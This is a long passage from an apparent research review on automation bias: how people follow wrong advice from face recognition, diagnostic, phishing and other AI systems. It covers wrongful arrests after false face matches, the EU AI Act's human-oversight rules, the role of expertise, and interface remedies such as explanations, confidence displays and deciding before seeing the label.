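### What a "same person" label does

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of the label itself by showing 343 volunteers (after exclusions) 12 difficult pairs of faces. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label with each pair, "same person" or "different people", presented as the decision of a computer or of another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so half of the labels were wrong.

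| | No label | Labelled "same person" | Labelled "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers whom volunteers judged to be the same person | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| True matches that volunteers recognised | 70% | 72% | 66% |

A wrong "same person" label added six percentage points of error, and a wrong "different people" label added four. The labels did not measurably change how well people could tell matching faces from strangers (d-prime stayed between 1.24 and 1.39), but they did change how readily people said "same". Howard and colleagues therefore argue that the labels biased people's decisions without distracting them from the faces.

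The effect is much smaller than the 29 points that wrong "harmless" labels added in Microsoft's phishing trial, perhaps partly because attentive volunteers could notice how often the labels were wrong. On average, labels shifted judgements by 0.39 of a step on the seven-point certainty scale. The paper's summary reports a shift of a full step, but that figure describes the middle of the scale.

Labels from a human influenced volunteers as much as labels from a computer, although the volunteers were more likely to say they distrusted other people than computers. The same influence could affect any procedure in which a second person reviews the first one's decision.

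Howard and colleagues were replicating an experiment by Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann, in which people followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), Barragan, Howard and colleagues found that labels had more influence when the faces wore masks.

Real face recognition systems are right far more often than half the time. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) used simulated advice that was right on 72 of 78 pairs of faces, and told their 129 participants so. People saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, gave a first answer, saw the advice and answered again. The advice raised overall accuracy, most at the two-second limit, but people were still less accurate than the simulated system alone. When the advice was wrong,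 their accuracy fell at every time limit.

Unlike passport officers, who can look again, participants in that experiment could not check the advice properly, because the faces had vanished before it appeared. They had only their memory of the two faces, and the system was right 92% of the time, so switching to its answer was usually sensible. Hua and colleagues also report that an earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

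Police software often shows a score for each candidate. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) had 149 online participants compare a robber's face with those of three candidates. All three were presumably innocent, and their "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 had nothing to do with their faces. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as most similar to the robber (4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 3.2 for the one with 84). But the scores made no difference when participants had to name the robber, and each candidate received about a third of the choices. The candidate with 98 also always came first on the page, so the similarity ratings may partly reflect position.

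Background information had a stronger effect. In a second task, participants who chose somebody picked the candidate with a record of similar crimes 51% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. Perhaps more importantly, 74% of participants in the first task identified one of the three innocent men as the robber, even though they could have answered "none of them".

### Two arrests after false matches

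In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car from someone he had met in a grocery store parking lot, and later learned the car was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. Such a score measures how similar two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Richardson spent 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). He says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

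The other case began with a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Face recognition software matched video of someone withdrawing money with a fake military ID to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman in Tennessee. The officer in charge seems to have relied on the match and on a comparison with her driver's licence and social media photographs, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Lipps spent at least four months in jail.

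At several points, somebody could have rejected the match:

| Possible check | Richardson | Lipps |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the faces again | The buyer and his brother looked at a photo line-up | The officer looked at more photographs of her |
| Ask where the suspect lives | Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away | Tennessee, and she says she had never been to North Dakota |
| Ask for records of that day | Time cards showed him at work | Bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee |
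| Investigate before moving the suspect to another state | He had already spent 33 days in jail | She had already spent four months in jail |

The police used only the first of these checks in time, and it was the weakest. Someone who resembles the thief in one photograph will probably resemble her in the next, so the extra pictures of Lipps added little. The line-up had the same fault. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group, explains in a lawsuit over another Florida arrest that the software selects an innocent candidate for resembling the culprit, while the police choose the other faces in the line-up for resembling the candidate. The witness may then pick the candidate because of the same resemblance to the culprit.

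Time cards and bank records are much better evidence because their errors don't depend on what anyone looks like. Richardson says no one contacted him to ask whether he had been in Florida.

The police dispute parts of these accounts. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says it is wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest, though the only other investigative step Reason found was the line-up. Fargo's police chief said there were gaps in the reporting.

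The Jacksonville arrest happened even though the sheriff had said a year earlier, about the other Florida case, that he would probably throw out an officer who brought him a face recognition hit as grounds for arrest. The sheriff's office that runs the Florida database also says that the database's results are never "matches" and require independent investigation.

Detroit police changed their rules after a wrongful arrest. In January 2020 they arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches, based on two blurry surveillance photographs, and held him for 30 hours, Metro Times reports. The department told WXYZ, a local television station, that officers had only general policies on technology and identification at the time. In 2023, after a pregnant woman said police had wrongly charged her with carjacking, the police chief announced that officers must have other evidence that a suspect had the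 means and opportunity to commit the crime. In its 2024 settlement with Williams, the department agreed to review its face recognition cases from 2017 to 2023 and to notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence, Fortune (2024) reports.

A rule like this protects people only if a line-up built around the software's candidate doesn't count as independent evidence. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article, proposes a good test, which is to ask what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the crime without the software's suggestion. According to the published accounts, there was no such evidence against either Richardson or Lipps.

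### How much the arrests can show

These cases have no unaided baseline in the usual sense. An analyst would have read the phishing email with or without a label, but without the software nobody in Fargo would have been looking at a woman in Tennessee. The false match's role in the arrest is therefore fairly clear, and clearer than the effect of AI advice on any single decision in the experiments. Why the officer accepted the match is less clear. The officer may have deferred to the software, or may have compared the photographs honestly and found them convincing, as many people would. The failure to look for other evidence fits automation bias better, but hurried detectives also neglect alibis when an informant gives them a name.

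The known wrongful arrests also cannot be used to estimate how often police accept false matches, because nobody publishes how many false matches officers review and reject. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 such arrests in the United States since 2019. If there were 15, police would have acted on half of the false matches they received if the total was 30, but on one in 200 if it was 3,000. The count also leaves out people whose innocence never came to light or whose lawyers never learned about the search.

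Police figures rarely help to measure over-reliance. In a trial of live face recognition, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, Eurasia Review reports. The police published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is wrong alerts as a share of all scans. For an officer who has just received an alert, the relevant rate is eight in 209, or nearly 4%. Neither rate shows how many of the eight alerts officers recognised as wrong before they stopped anybody.

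### Article 14 and the two-person check

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor, interpret and override a system while staying aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

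Awareness is a modest requirement, because a provider could presumably satisfy this part of the law by warning overseers about automation bias, without changing their decisions much. Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed labels that they had been told to ignore.

The fifth paragraph of *Article 14* covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face captured by a camera, but not a gate that only confirms a traveller's claimed identity. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

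The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

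A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. The untrained volunteers in the study by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the false matches at the strict threshold. If two of them made unrelated errors, both would accept only 4.4% (0.21 × 0.21). But they look at the same two faces, and some pairs fool nearly everyone. Suppose reviewers accept half of the false matches 40% of the time and the other half 2% of the time. The average is still 21%, but the two would both wrongly accept 8% of the false matches, almost twice as many.

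Both reviewers may also see the same "match" on the screen, which makes each of them a little more likely to agree. If the second reviewer knows that the first said yes, that may sway her too, since Howard and colleagues found that a human's label influences people as much as a computer's. The word "separately" in the Act suggests that each person should reach her own conclusion, but it doesn't clearly require that the second be unaware of the first one's answer. According to the Act's preamble, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of the two may be the person operating the system, who will normally have seen its result. Stewart and Kukucka recommend a stricter check, in which a qualified colleague compares the faces without knowing the first decision.

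Requiring a second reviewer also increases the number of true matches missed. Edakoth's volunteers recognised only 67% of true matches. If two such reviewers had to confirm each match independently, they would both confirm only 45% of the true ones, and the rest would go unused. Trained examiners should do better, but a police force that expects losses on this scale has a reason to seek an exemption.

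The Act's two-person requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most harm in these areas, and the protection that a suspect or traveller gets may depend on the country.

Even two independent reviewers would not have prevented a recent arrest in Jacksonville. Biometric Update reports that a sex offender had used a supermarket manager's Facebook photographs on a dating app, and that the software led police to the manager. The photographs did show the manager, so two careful examiners would have correctly confirmed the match. The police would still have needed to ask who had sent the pictures.

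## Does domain knowledge protect against wrong advice?

Derivative classifiers know one weapon system in depth, yet in Sandia's experiment wrong labels seem to have led some of them to pass classified excerpts. But specialist face examiners picked the wrong person much less often than passport officers did, and West Point cadets switched to wrong advice less often than members of the public did. These results are hard to combine, partly because "expertise" can mean at least four things, and a person may have some of them without the others.

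Skill at the task is how often somebody gets the answer right without help. Researchers often estimate it from years in the job, which is a poor measure. The passport officers' accuracy was not clearly related to their length of service, and the newest phishing analysts caught the most attacks. Knowledge of AI means understanding how such systems work and why they fail. Experience of a particular system's errors is more specific. An analyst who has never studied machine learning may have learned, over months of use, that her classifier misses attacks hidden in QR codes.

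A skilled analyst can see that a recommendation is wrong, as long as she looks at the item. Years in the job may give her the confidence to overrule the classifier, whether or not she is right to. If she understands AI, she knows that errors will occur, though seldom which ones, and if she has experience of the system's errors, she knows where to look for them. But skill, time in the job, knowledge of AI and experience of the system's errors can each also lead her to check less. A veteran may work by routine, someone who understands the technology may be impressed by it, and an analyst who thinks she knows her classifier's weak spots may stop checking anything else.

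### Knowledge of AI

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, quizzed 175 adults on mathematics, logic and machine learning. The participants then had to tell similar animals apart (leopards from jaguars, for example) and say which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They saw no recommendation on a quarter of the questions. On the rest they saw the output of a real image-recognition model, and the researchers had picked the questions so that half of these recommendations were wrong.

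| Share of answers that were right | Unaided | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Crowds | 72% | 90% | 35% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 36 percentage points on both tasks. Unaided people did about equally well on the questions the model got right and the ones it got wrong, so question difficulty doesn't explain the drop. The model made so many errors on the crowds that its advice lowered overall accuracy there from 72% to about 63%.

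The 19 people with the highest scores in both mathematics and machine learning coped better with wrong advice than most of the others, although they had not done significantly better without AI help. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by a statistically significant amount only on questions where they had to watch videos explaining the model. It may still have hurt their accuracy on the other questions, since a statistical test on only 19 people could easily miss a real drop.

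Knowledge of mathematics seemed to matter at least as much as knowledge of machine learning. When the groups had similar mathematics scores, those with middling machine learning scores did not do significantly better than those with low ones. On some of the animal questions, the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities, a clear sign that its prediction was uncertain. Among people who watched a video showing these numbers, those with high mathematics scores tended to reject the advice more often, while those with low scores tended to accept it more often. Most of these differences were too small to be significant on their own, but they suggest that technical knowledge can help people recognize uncertainty when the output shows it, which does not happen when the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

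An organisation that wants staff with machine-learning knowledge should test for it rather than rely on self-assessment. Among people who described themselves as machine-learning experts, the largest group was those who scored low on the machine-learning questions.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, provides the best-controlled evidence from another expert profession. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. Three physicians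 scored the answers without knowing each doctor's group.

Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right for 90.5% of the doctors given sound recommendations and 76.1% of those given flawed ones.

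These averages cover all six patients, but only three had a flawed recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the affected patients was about 28 points. Only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

So 20 hours of training did not stop these doctors from following wrong advice, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because it had no untrained group. It also had no unaided group. It compared doctors given wrong advice with doctors given correct advice, so the gap between them includes the benefit of correct advice as well as any harm from wrong advice. If unaided doctors would have named the right diagnosis 80% of the time, correct advice would account for about ten points of the gap in first-choice diagnoses and wrong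 advice for only four. The trial's conclusion that wrong recommendations degraded performance by inducing automation bias is plausible, but it needs an unaided group to support it. Bono's phishing trial had one, so its 29 points are clearer evidence of added error.

### Experience of a system's errors

Experience with the system is the least tested of the four kinds of expertise, because hardly anyone in these experiments had used the system before. Suresh and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which a high stated accuracy somewhat raised people's trust in a model, but seeing how the model performed could override that effect. In Suresh and colleagues' own experiment, how often people followed the model was unrelated to the accuracy stated in the videos, which ranged from 72% to 93%.

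People can lose trust in a system without being told the right answers. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for injuries in X-rays of arms and hands, with help from a system that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Each person judged three examinations and never learned the true diagnoses, yet trust in the system fell in both groups. Lower trust didn't mean that they judged individual recommendations well, though. The system's feedback helped in most conditions, but not when it was wrong.

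A security analyst would usually gather this experience much more slowly, and unevenly. She discovers a false alarm when she investigates it, but she learns of a miss only if somebody else finds the attack. After a year with the same classifier, she may know a lot about its false alarms and almost nothing about its misses.

### Training in the task itself

Professional training might protect better against wrong advice than knowledge of AI does, because it concerns the item being judged. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 other people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific, sincere and directed at effort instead of ability. A language model supplied the labels, which were right on 80% of the items.

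| Share of answers that were wrong | Tutors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Items the AI got wrong, no label shown | 52% | 54% |
| Items the AI got wrong, label shown | 66% | 76% |
| Items the AI got right, no label shown | 25% | 22% |
| Items the AI got right, label shown | 21% | 13% |

The AI's labels influenced the tutors less than they influenced people with no tutoring experience. Wrong labels added about 14 points of error for the tutors and 22 for the others, while correct labels removed about five points for the tutors and nine for the others. The tutors were no better at telling correct labels from wrong ones: d-prime, calculated from the group averages, is about 0.4 for both groups. Because the AI was right four times out of five, giving its advice less weight lowered the tutors' accuracy. In two of the four displays that included AI advice, they did significantly worse overall than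 the others.

Chen and colleagues call the tutors experts, but on their own the tutors were right 70% of the time and the others 71%. Everyone had just completed a short lesson on effective praise, which may have been enough to close any gap in skill. The tutors' background seems to have given them confidence in their own view without giving them a better one. (They were also much younger, 22 on average against 39, so age or effort could explain some of the difference.)

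Studies of doctors are a stronger test, because training makes a larger difference to what doctors can see. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed decisions from four experiments on knee scans, heart traces, spine X-rays and videos of the gut. They report 330 clinicians, but their descriptions of the four experiments add up to 314. In each experiment, the clinicians answered, saw advice that was right 70% to 80% of the time, and answered again.

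Campagner and colleagues measure automation bias with an odds ratio that compares how often clinicians gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept one. Across all four experiments it was 0.19, or very roughly one right answer lost for every five kept. The novices in the opening section, who judged photographs of skin lesions, score about 1.2 by the same formula. A matching ratio, which the researchers call self-anchoring bias, compares how often clinicians refused a useful correction with how often they accepted one. It was 2.0 overall, so they turned down about two useful corrections for each one they took.

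| | Right answers lost to wrong advice (odds ratio) | Useful corrections refused (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Gut videos, trainees | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| Gut videos, specialists | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| Heart traces, novices | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Heart traces, experts | 0.13 | 3.80 |
| Spine X-rays, residents | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Spine X-rays, specialists | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The heart-trace figures are for advice given without an explanation. On the gut videos and heart traces, the more experienced group gave up fewer right answers and rejected more corrections, much like the tutors. Only the difference in rejected corrections on the heart traces is statistically clear. The X-ray results show the opposite pattern, but they are weak evidence because only seven orthopaedists took part and each judged 12 images.

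Refusing correct advice isn't always a mistake in reasoning. The radiologists who read the knee scans had the most extreme self-anchoring score, 6.94, and Campagner and colleagues suggest a campaign to make them more aware of what the technology can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, and the simulated AI was right 80%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI would be right in just over half of their disagreements. A radiologist who never changed her mind would be almost as accurate on average as one who always followed the AI. To benefit from the advice, she would have to recognise which recommendations were good, and telling her to trust the system more wouldn't teach her that.

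*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* suggests that senior doctors can be better at judging when to reject an AI's advice. When clinicians' first diagnoses differed from the AI's, professors accepted its recommendation 66% of the time, senior residents 84% and junior residents 80%. After rejecting it, professors reached the right diagnosis more often than junior residents did (11 of 26 cases, compared with 8 of 48), but they were still wrong in most of those cases.

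### Resisting wrong advice or knowing more to begin with

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results.

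| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review concludes that experience weakened the effect of wrong suggestions without removing it. That may be true, but neither column shows how the radiologists did without AI, so we can't tell why the very experienced ones did better. They may have been more willing to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it, or they may have started with more right answers and given them up as readily as everyone else.

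Let *u* be the share of these mammograms that a group would get right unaided, and *s* the share of those right answers that it gives up after seeing wrong advice. If nobody moves from a wrong answer to the right one because of wrong advice, the group's final accuracy is

*u* × (1 − *s*)

Invented values of *u* and *s* show that both explanations fit the published figures:

| | Unaided accuracy (*u*) | Right answers given up (*s*) | Final accuracy |
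|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill differs: inexperienced | 35% | 43% | 20% |
| Only skill differs: very experienced | 80% | 43% | 46% |
| Only resistance differs: inexperienced | 65% | 70% | 20% |
| Only resistance differs: very experienced | 65% | 30% | 46% |

If the advantage comes from skill, a hospital or a security team should train people in the task. If it comes from resistance to wrong advice, teaching people when to stand by their own answers might provide some of the benefit with less training.

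To tell them apart, researchers would have to give both groups the same items, some unaided and some with wrong advice, and compare how far each group's performance falls below its own unaided baseline. They would also need to show correct advice on comparable items. Otherwise, they couldn't distinguish a group that recognizes wrong advice from one that ignores all advice, as the tutors partly did.

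Even when a study measures unaided accuracy, the answer can depend on how researchers calculate the loss. In the experiment by Suresh and colleagues, people agreed with 78% of the wrong recommendations about animals and 65% of those about crowds. Their unaided accuracy was also 13 points higher on crowds, which accounts for the whole difference, so the wrong recommendations added 36 points of error on both tasks. As a share of the answers people got right unaided, however, the loss was about 62% on animals and 50% on crowds. Added error can't exceed unaided accuracy, so it tends to make weak groups look less harmed than they are. Studies that compare skilled and unskilled people should report both the added error and the share of right answers lost.

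By this test, the best evidence that any knowledgeable group resists wrong advice comes from the 19 high scorers in that experiment, who had an advantage only when the advice was wrong. But their knowledge was of mathematics and machine learning, not of animals or crowds. The closest evidence on domain knowledge in security work is Sandia's case study of nuclear fuel-cycle experts. Wrong boxes did not push the experts' accuracy below its unaided level, but the study was too small to settle the question.

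The professional phishing analysts abandoned about a third of their correct answers when an attack was labelled harmless, but the study had no novice group for comparison. The untrained volunteers in the face-matching experiments can't serve as that group, because the task, the labels and the error rates were all different.

### Why knowledgeable people still follow errors

Domain knowledge helps professionals catch wrong advice only if they use it to check that advice, and most explanations of why they follow wrong advice are reasons they might not check. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for the trial of doctors in Pakistan, mentions long shifts, reduced vigilance, diffusion of responsibility, overconfidence in technology and cognitive offloading (letting the machine do the thinking). The trial did not measure these separately. It scored the doctors' diagnoses, and a wrong diagnosis does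 not show whether the doctor checked the advice and was persuaded or never checked it.

The effect on attention has the most direct evidence. In a mammography study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that they looked at these cases less often and for less time, and knowledge about tumours doesn't help a radiologist who doesn't look at the tumour. The novices who searched baggage images with a mouse also stopped sooner when an aid was present. The evidence is less certain that highlighting one part of an item draws attention away from the rest. In the tutoring experiment, highlighted words had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong labels, and the Sandia document experiment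 couldn't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the rest of the display.

Checking also takes time, which may lead people to accept errors. People in the tutoring experiment spent six or seven seconds on each item when they saw only a label and ten to 13 seconds when they also had an explanation to read, without becoming significantly more accurate. The experiment did not test whether the extra time made people accept more errors. In a large annotation experiment, laypeople corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra work. None of the studies of tutors or clinicians varied how much work it took to reject the advice, so the same effect in professionals is still an inference.

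Another possibility is that a recommendation shapes people's views before they have formed their own. The clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues answered before seeing the AI's recommendation and seldom gave up a right answer, whereas the phishing analysts saw the label from the start and gave up many. This fits the explanation, but the two groups differed in almost everything else. A better comparison is the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, although its participants were not specialists. Answering first brought how much they relied on the AI closer to the ideal, but it did not help them choose when to rely on it.

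A record of correct advice is thought to make people less vigilant, and some researchers deliberately build one into their experiments. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions and Chen and colleagues with five. Neither experiment had a group that saw errors from the start, so neither measured the effect of the early correct advice. In Sandia's letter searches, more accurate boxes only sometimes made people worse at catching the remaining errors. The doctors in Pakistan saw just six recommendations, half of them wrong in one group, which is too few to make anyone less vigilant during the trial. They may have arrived with a high opinion of ChatGPT, but people evidently don't need a long run of good advice on the same task to follow errors.

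The explanation with the least evidence is that people go along with a machine because disagreeing would expose them to blame. An analyst who misses an attack can point to the classifier if she followed it, but has to defend her own judgment if she overruled it. Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can help reduce automation bias. That could work if they expect to answer for every error, but it could backfire if managers question only the decisions that went against the machine. Participants in these experiments faced no such questioning and still followed wrong advice, so fear of blame can't be the whole explanation. To test its effect directly, researchers could tell some professionals that a supervisor will review every recommendation they override, tell others that the supervisor will review a random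 sample of all their decisions, and give both groups the same planted errors.

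## Changing the advice or the workflow to reduce over-reliance

If knowledge of the job doesn't reliably protect analysts from wrong advice, an organisation can add a reason to each label, show how confident the classifier is, hold back the label until the analyst has answered, or warn analysts that labels are sometimes wrong. Any of these changes may make analysts agree with the AI less often, but that alone doesn't improve their decisions.

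### Two numbers for every remedy

Suppose a warning makes analysts ten percentage points less likely to accept any label, correct or wrong. In a two-class task, rejecting a label means choosing the other one. If the classifier is right on 90 of every 100 items, the warning therefore prevents one error of over-reliance and causes nine of under-reliance.

To judge a remedy, one therefore needs both its gain on the items the AI gets wrong (*g*) and its cost on the items the AI gets right (*c*). If the AI is right on a share *p* of the items, and accepting a wrong label does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the remedy is worthwhile when

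*k* × *g* × (1 − *p*) > *c* × *p*

If the remedy lowers agreement equally for right and wrong recommendations, *g* equals *c*, and the remedy helps only if *k* exceeds *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). That threshold is 9 for a classifier that is right 90% of the time, and 19 for the "harmless" labels in Microsoft's phishing trial, which were right 95% of the time. Some attacks do that much harm. But a remedy that raises *g* without raising *c* helps whatever the value of *k*, because people have become better at choosing which recommendations to refuse.

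### Explanations

Sandia's document experiment couldn't isolate the effect of explanations, but an earlier experiment on spam varied them directly. In *Sage Advice?* (Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues, 2021), 200 online workers each judged 80 emails, half of them spam. They saw a model's verdict and facts about each email, such as whether it contained a link or implied urgency, but not the email itself. The verdict appeared either alone or with a graph or table showing three or seven features and their importance to the model. The verdicts were right half the time for one group of workers and 88% of the time for the other.

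The explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and workers took longer with the seven-feature table than with the bare verdict. When the model called a spam email harmless, workers who saw more explanation were more likely to agree, especially with the 88% model, and no measurable gain elsewhere offset this harm. Workers with the more accurate model rejected more false alarms than workers with the less accurate one.

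This is better evidence than the document study, though still limited. In the 88% group, each worker saw only one missed spam email with each kind of display. If the two groups were equal in size, that makes about 100 decisions per display, compared with perhaps 28 in the critical condition of the document study.

Stites and colleagues created the wrong verdicts by reversing correct ones and leaving the features and their weights unchanged. The features that had led the model to call an email spam appeared under the verdict "not spam". An attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch, but showing more features made people more likely to accept the verdict. In a real miss, the features would tend to support the wrong verdict, so the explanation would probably be even more convincing.

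One reason explanations don't expose errors is that people often don't read them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people online to predict from students' records who would drop out of university. The 283 participants in their analysis gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and answered again. Some got no explanation, while others got the same information about which facts had mattered, shown as highlighted data, a bar chart or text.

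In one task, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer inside the explanation. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. They had little reason to read closely, because in every case the AI had agreed with their first answer. People spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

Explanations are therefore least likely to help when the person and the AI have made the same mistake. The skin cancer experiment showed that this is common.

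Accuracy in the drop-out task rose from 65.5% before the advice to 72.3% after it, close to the AI's own 73%. These figures include people who saw no explanation, so the increase measures the benefit of getting advice, with or without an explanation. People took about four times as long to decide with a written explanation as with none. Those who spent more than 20 seconds on the second decision were right less often (66.8%) than those who spent under two seconds (75.1%), perhaps because they slowed down on the harder cases.

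Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make the AI's answer easier to check. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the effort of doing the task themselves and the benefit of getting it right. An analyst can check a claim about a link's domain in seconds. Checking seven weighted features takes longer, because she still has to decide what they add up to. This would explain why the longer lists didn't help the spam workers, but not why the lists made people accept more misses. Explaining that requires a further assumption, such as that people treat a longer explanation as a sign of a more careful verdict.

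*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, distinguishes between explanations that are plausible (people find them coherent), faithful (they reflect how the model reached its answer) and useful (they help people do what they are trying to do). A language model can write a plausible explanation that is not faithful, which may give people unjustified confidence in a wrong answer. Even a faithful explanation may not be useful to an analyst, since an accurate account of why a classifier cleared an email doesn't tell her what the classifier overlooked.

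### Confidence displays

A confidence display could help people decide which recommendations to check. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) tested one on 201 people recruited online. For each of 32 photographs of plants and animals, participants picked one of six names, saw the same names ranked by an image-recognition model, and then gave a final answer. About half also saw the probability the model gave each name, with a coloured bar from green (likely) to red (unlikely).

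People who saw the probabilities were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking. The model's first choice was right 59% of the time. The gain was clear only for plants, which participants said they knew less about. For animals, the probabilities made people who claimed more knowledge less confident, but had no significant effect on accuracy.

The researchers did not separate results by whether the model's first choice was right, so the experiment provides neither of the two numbers. A gain of five points is about 1.6 photographs per person. The whole gain could come from the 19 photographs that the model got right, if seeing the probabilities led people to choose the top name more often.

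The display was also misleading for many photographs. For 14 of the 32, the correct name had a red bar, meaning a probability of 25% or less. For five of those 14, the model's top five names didn't include the correct one, so the researchers added it with a probability below 1%.

Confidence figures help people check the right items only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors, and analysts who see no confidence figures catch 50 of them. With the figures, they check doubtful labels more carefully and confident ones less, so they catch 80% of the low-confidence errors and 20% of the high-confidence ones. They now catch 56 errors if 60 of the 100 are low-confidence, but only 44 if 60 are high-confidence, which is fewer than they caught without the figures.

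In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence scores of GPT-5-mini, a recent language model, were distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers. On three sets of questions about detecting deception, a right answer was no more likely to have a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

This also limits systems that use confidence to decide which items a person reviews, as an organisation might when it automatically closes emails classified as harmless. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions. On another 8.9%, it was wrong and people were right. Perfect routing would therefore have reached almost 78% accuracy, but routing by confidence reached 69.3%. The experiment was too small to establish a gain of 0.4 points, but it suggests that confidence scores did little to identify the questions where people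 could help.

Attackers make the problem worse in security work. A phisher who can test emails against a commercial filter may send only those that pass with high confidence. A chat assistant's confident tone can mislead in the same way as a high confidence score, because both reflect how sure the system appears to be, not whether it is right.

### Deciding before seeing the label

People who have to answer before they see the AI's label can't use it as a substitute for looking for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) call designs like this cognitive forcing, because they make people think before they can accept advice. Their experiment, as summarised by Spillner and colleagues, compared three such designs, including deciding first, with ordinary explanations. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than the explanations did, but people liked them less.

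Other experiments partly support this. Green and Chen found that people and AI performed better together when the person decided before seeing the AI's advice. Fogliato and colleagues found that people who decided first agreed with the AI less often. Lower agreement could mean better judgement or more stubbornness, and in their re-analysis, Guo and colleagues found no improvement in how people chose when to rely on the AI.

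The phishing trial suggests what would happen if deciding first completely removed the labels' influence on professional analysts. They would regain the 29 points of accuracy they lost when "harmless" labels were wrong, but lose the 21 points they gained when those labels were correct. Hiding the labels would have the same effect. Deciding first is better only if analysts later accept more of the useful corrections than the harmful ones.

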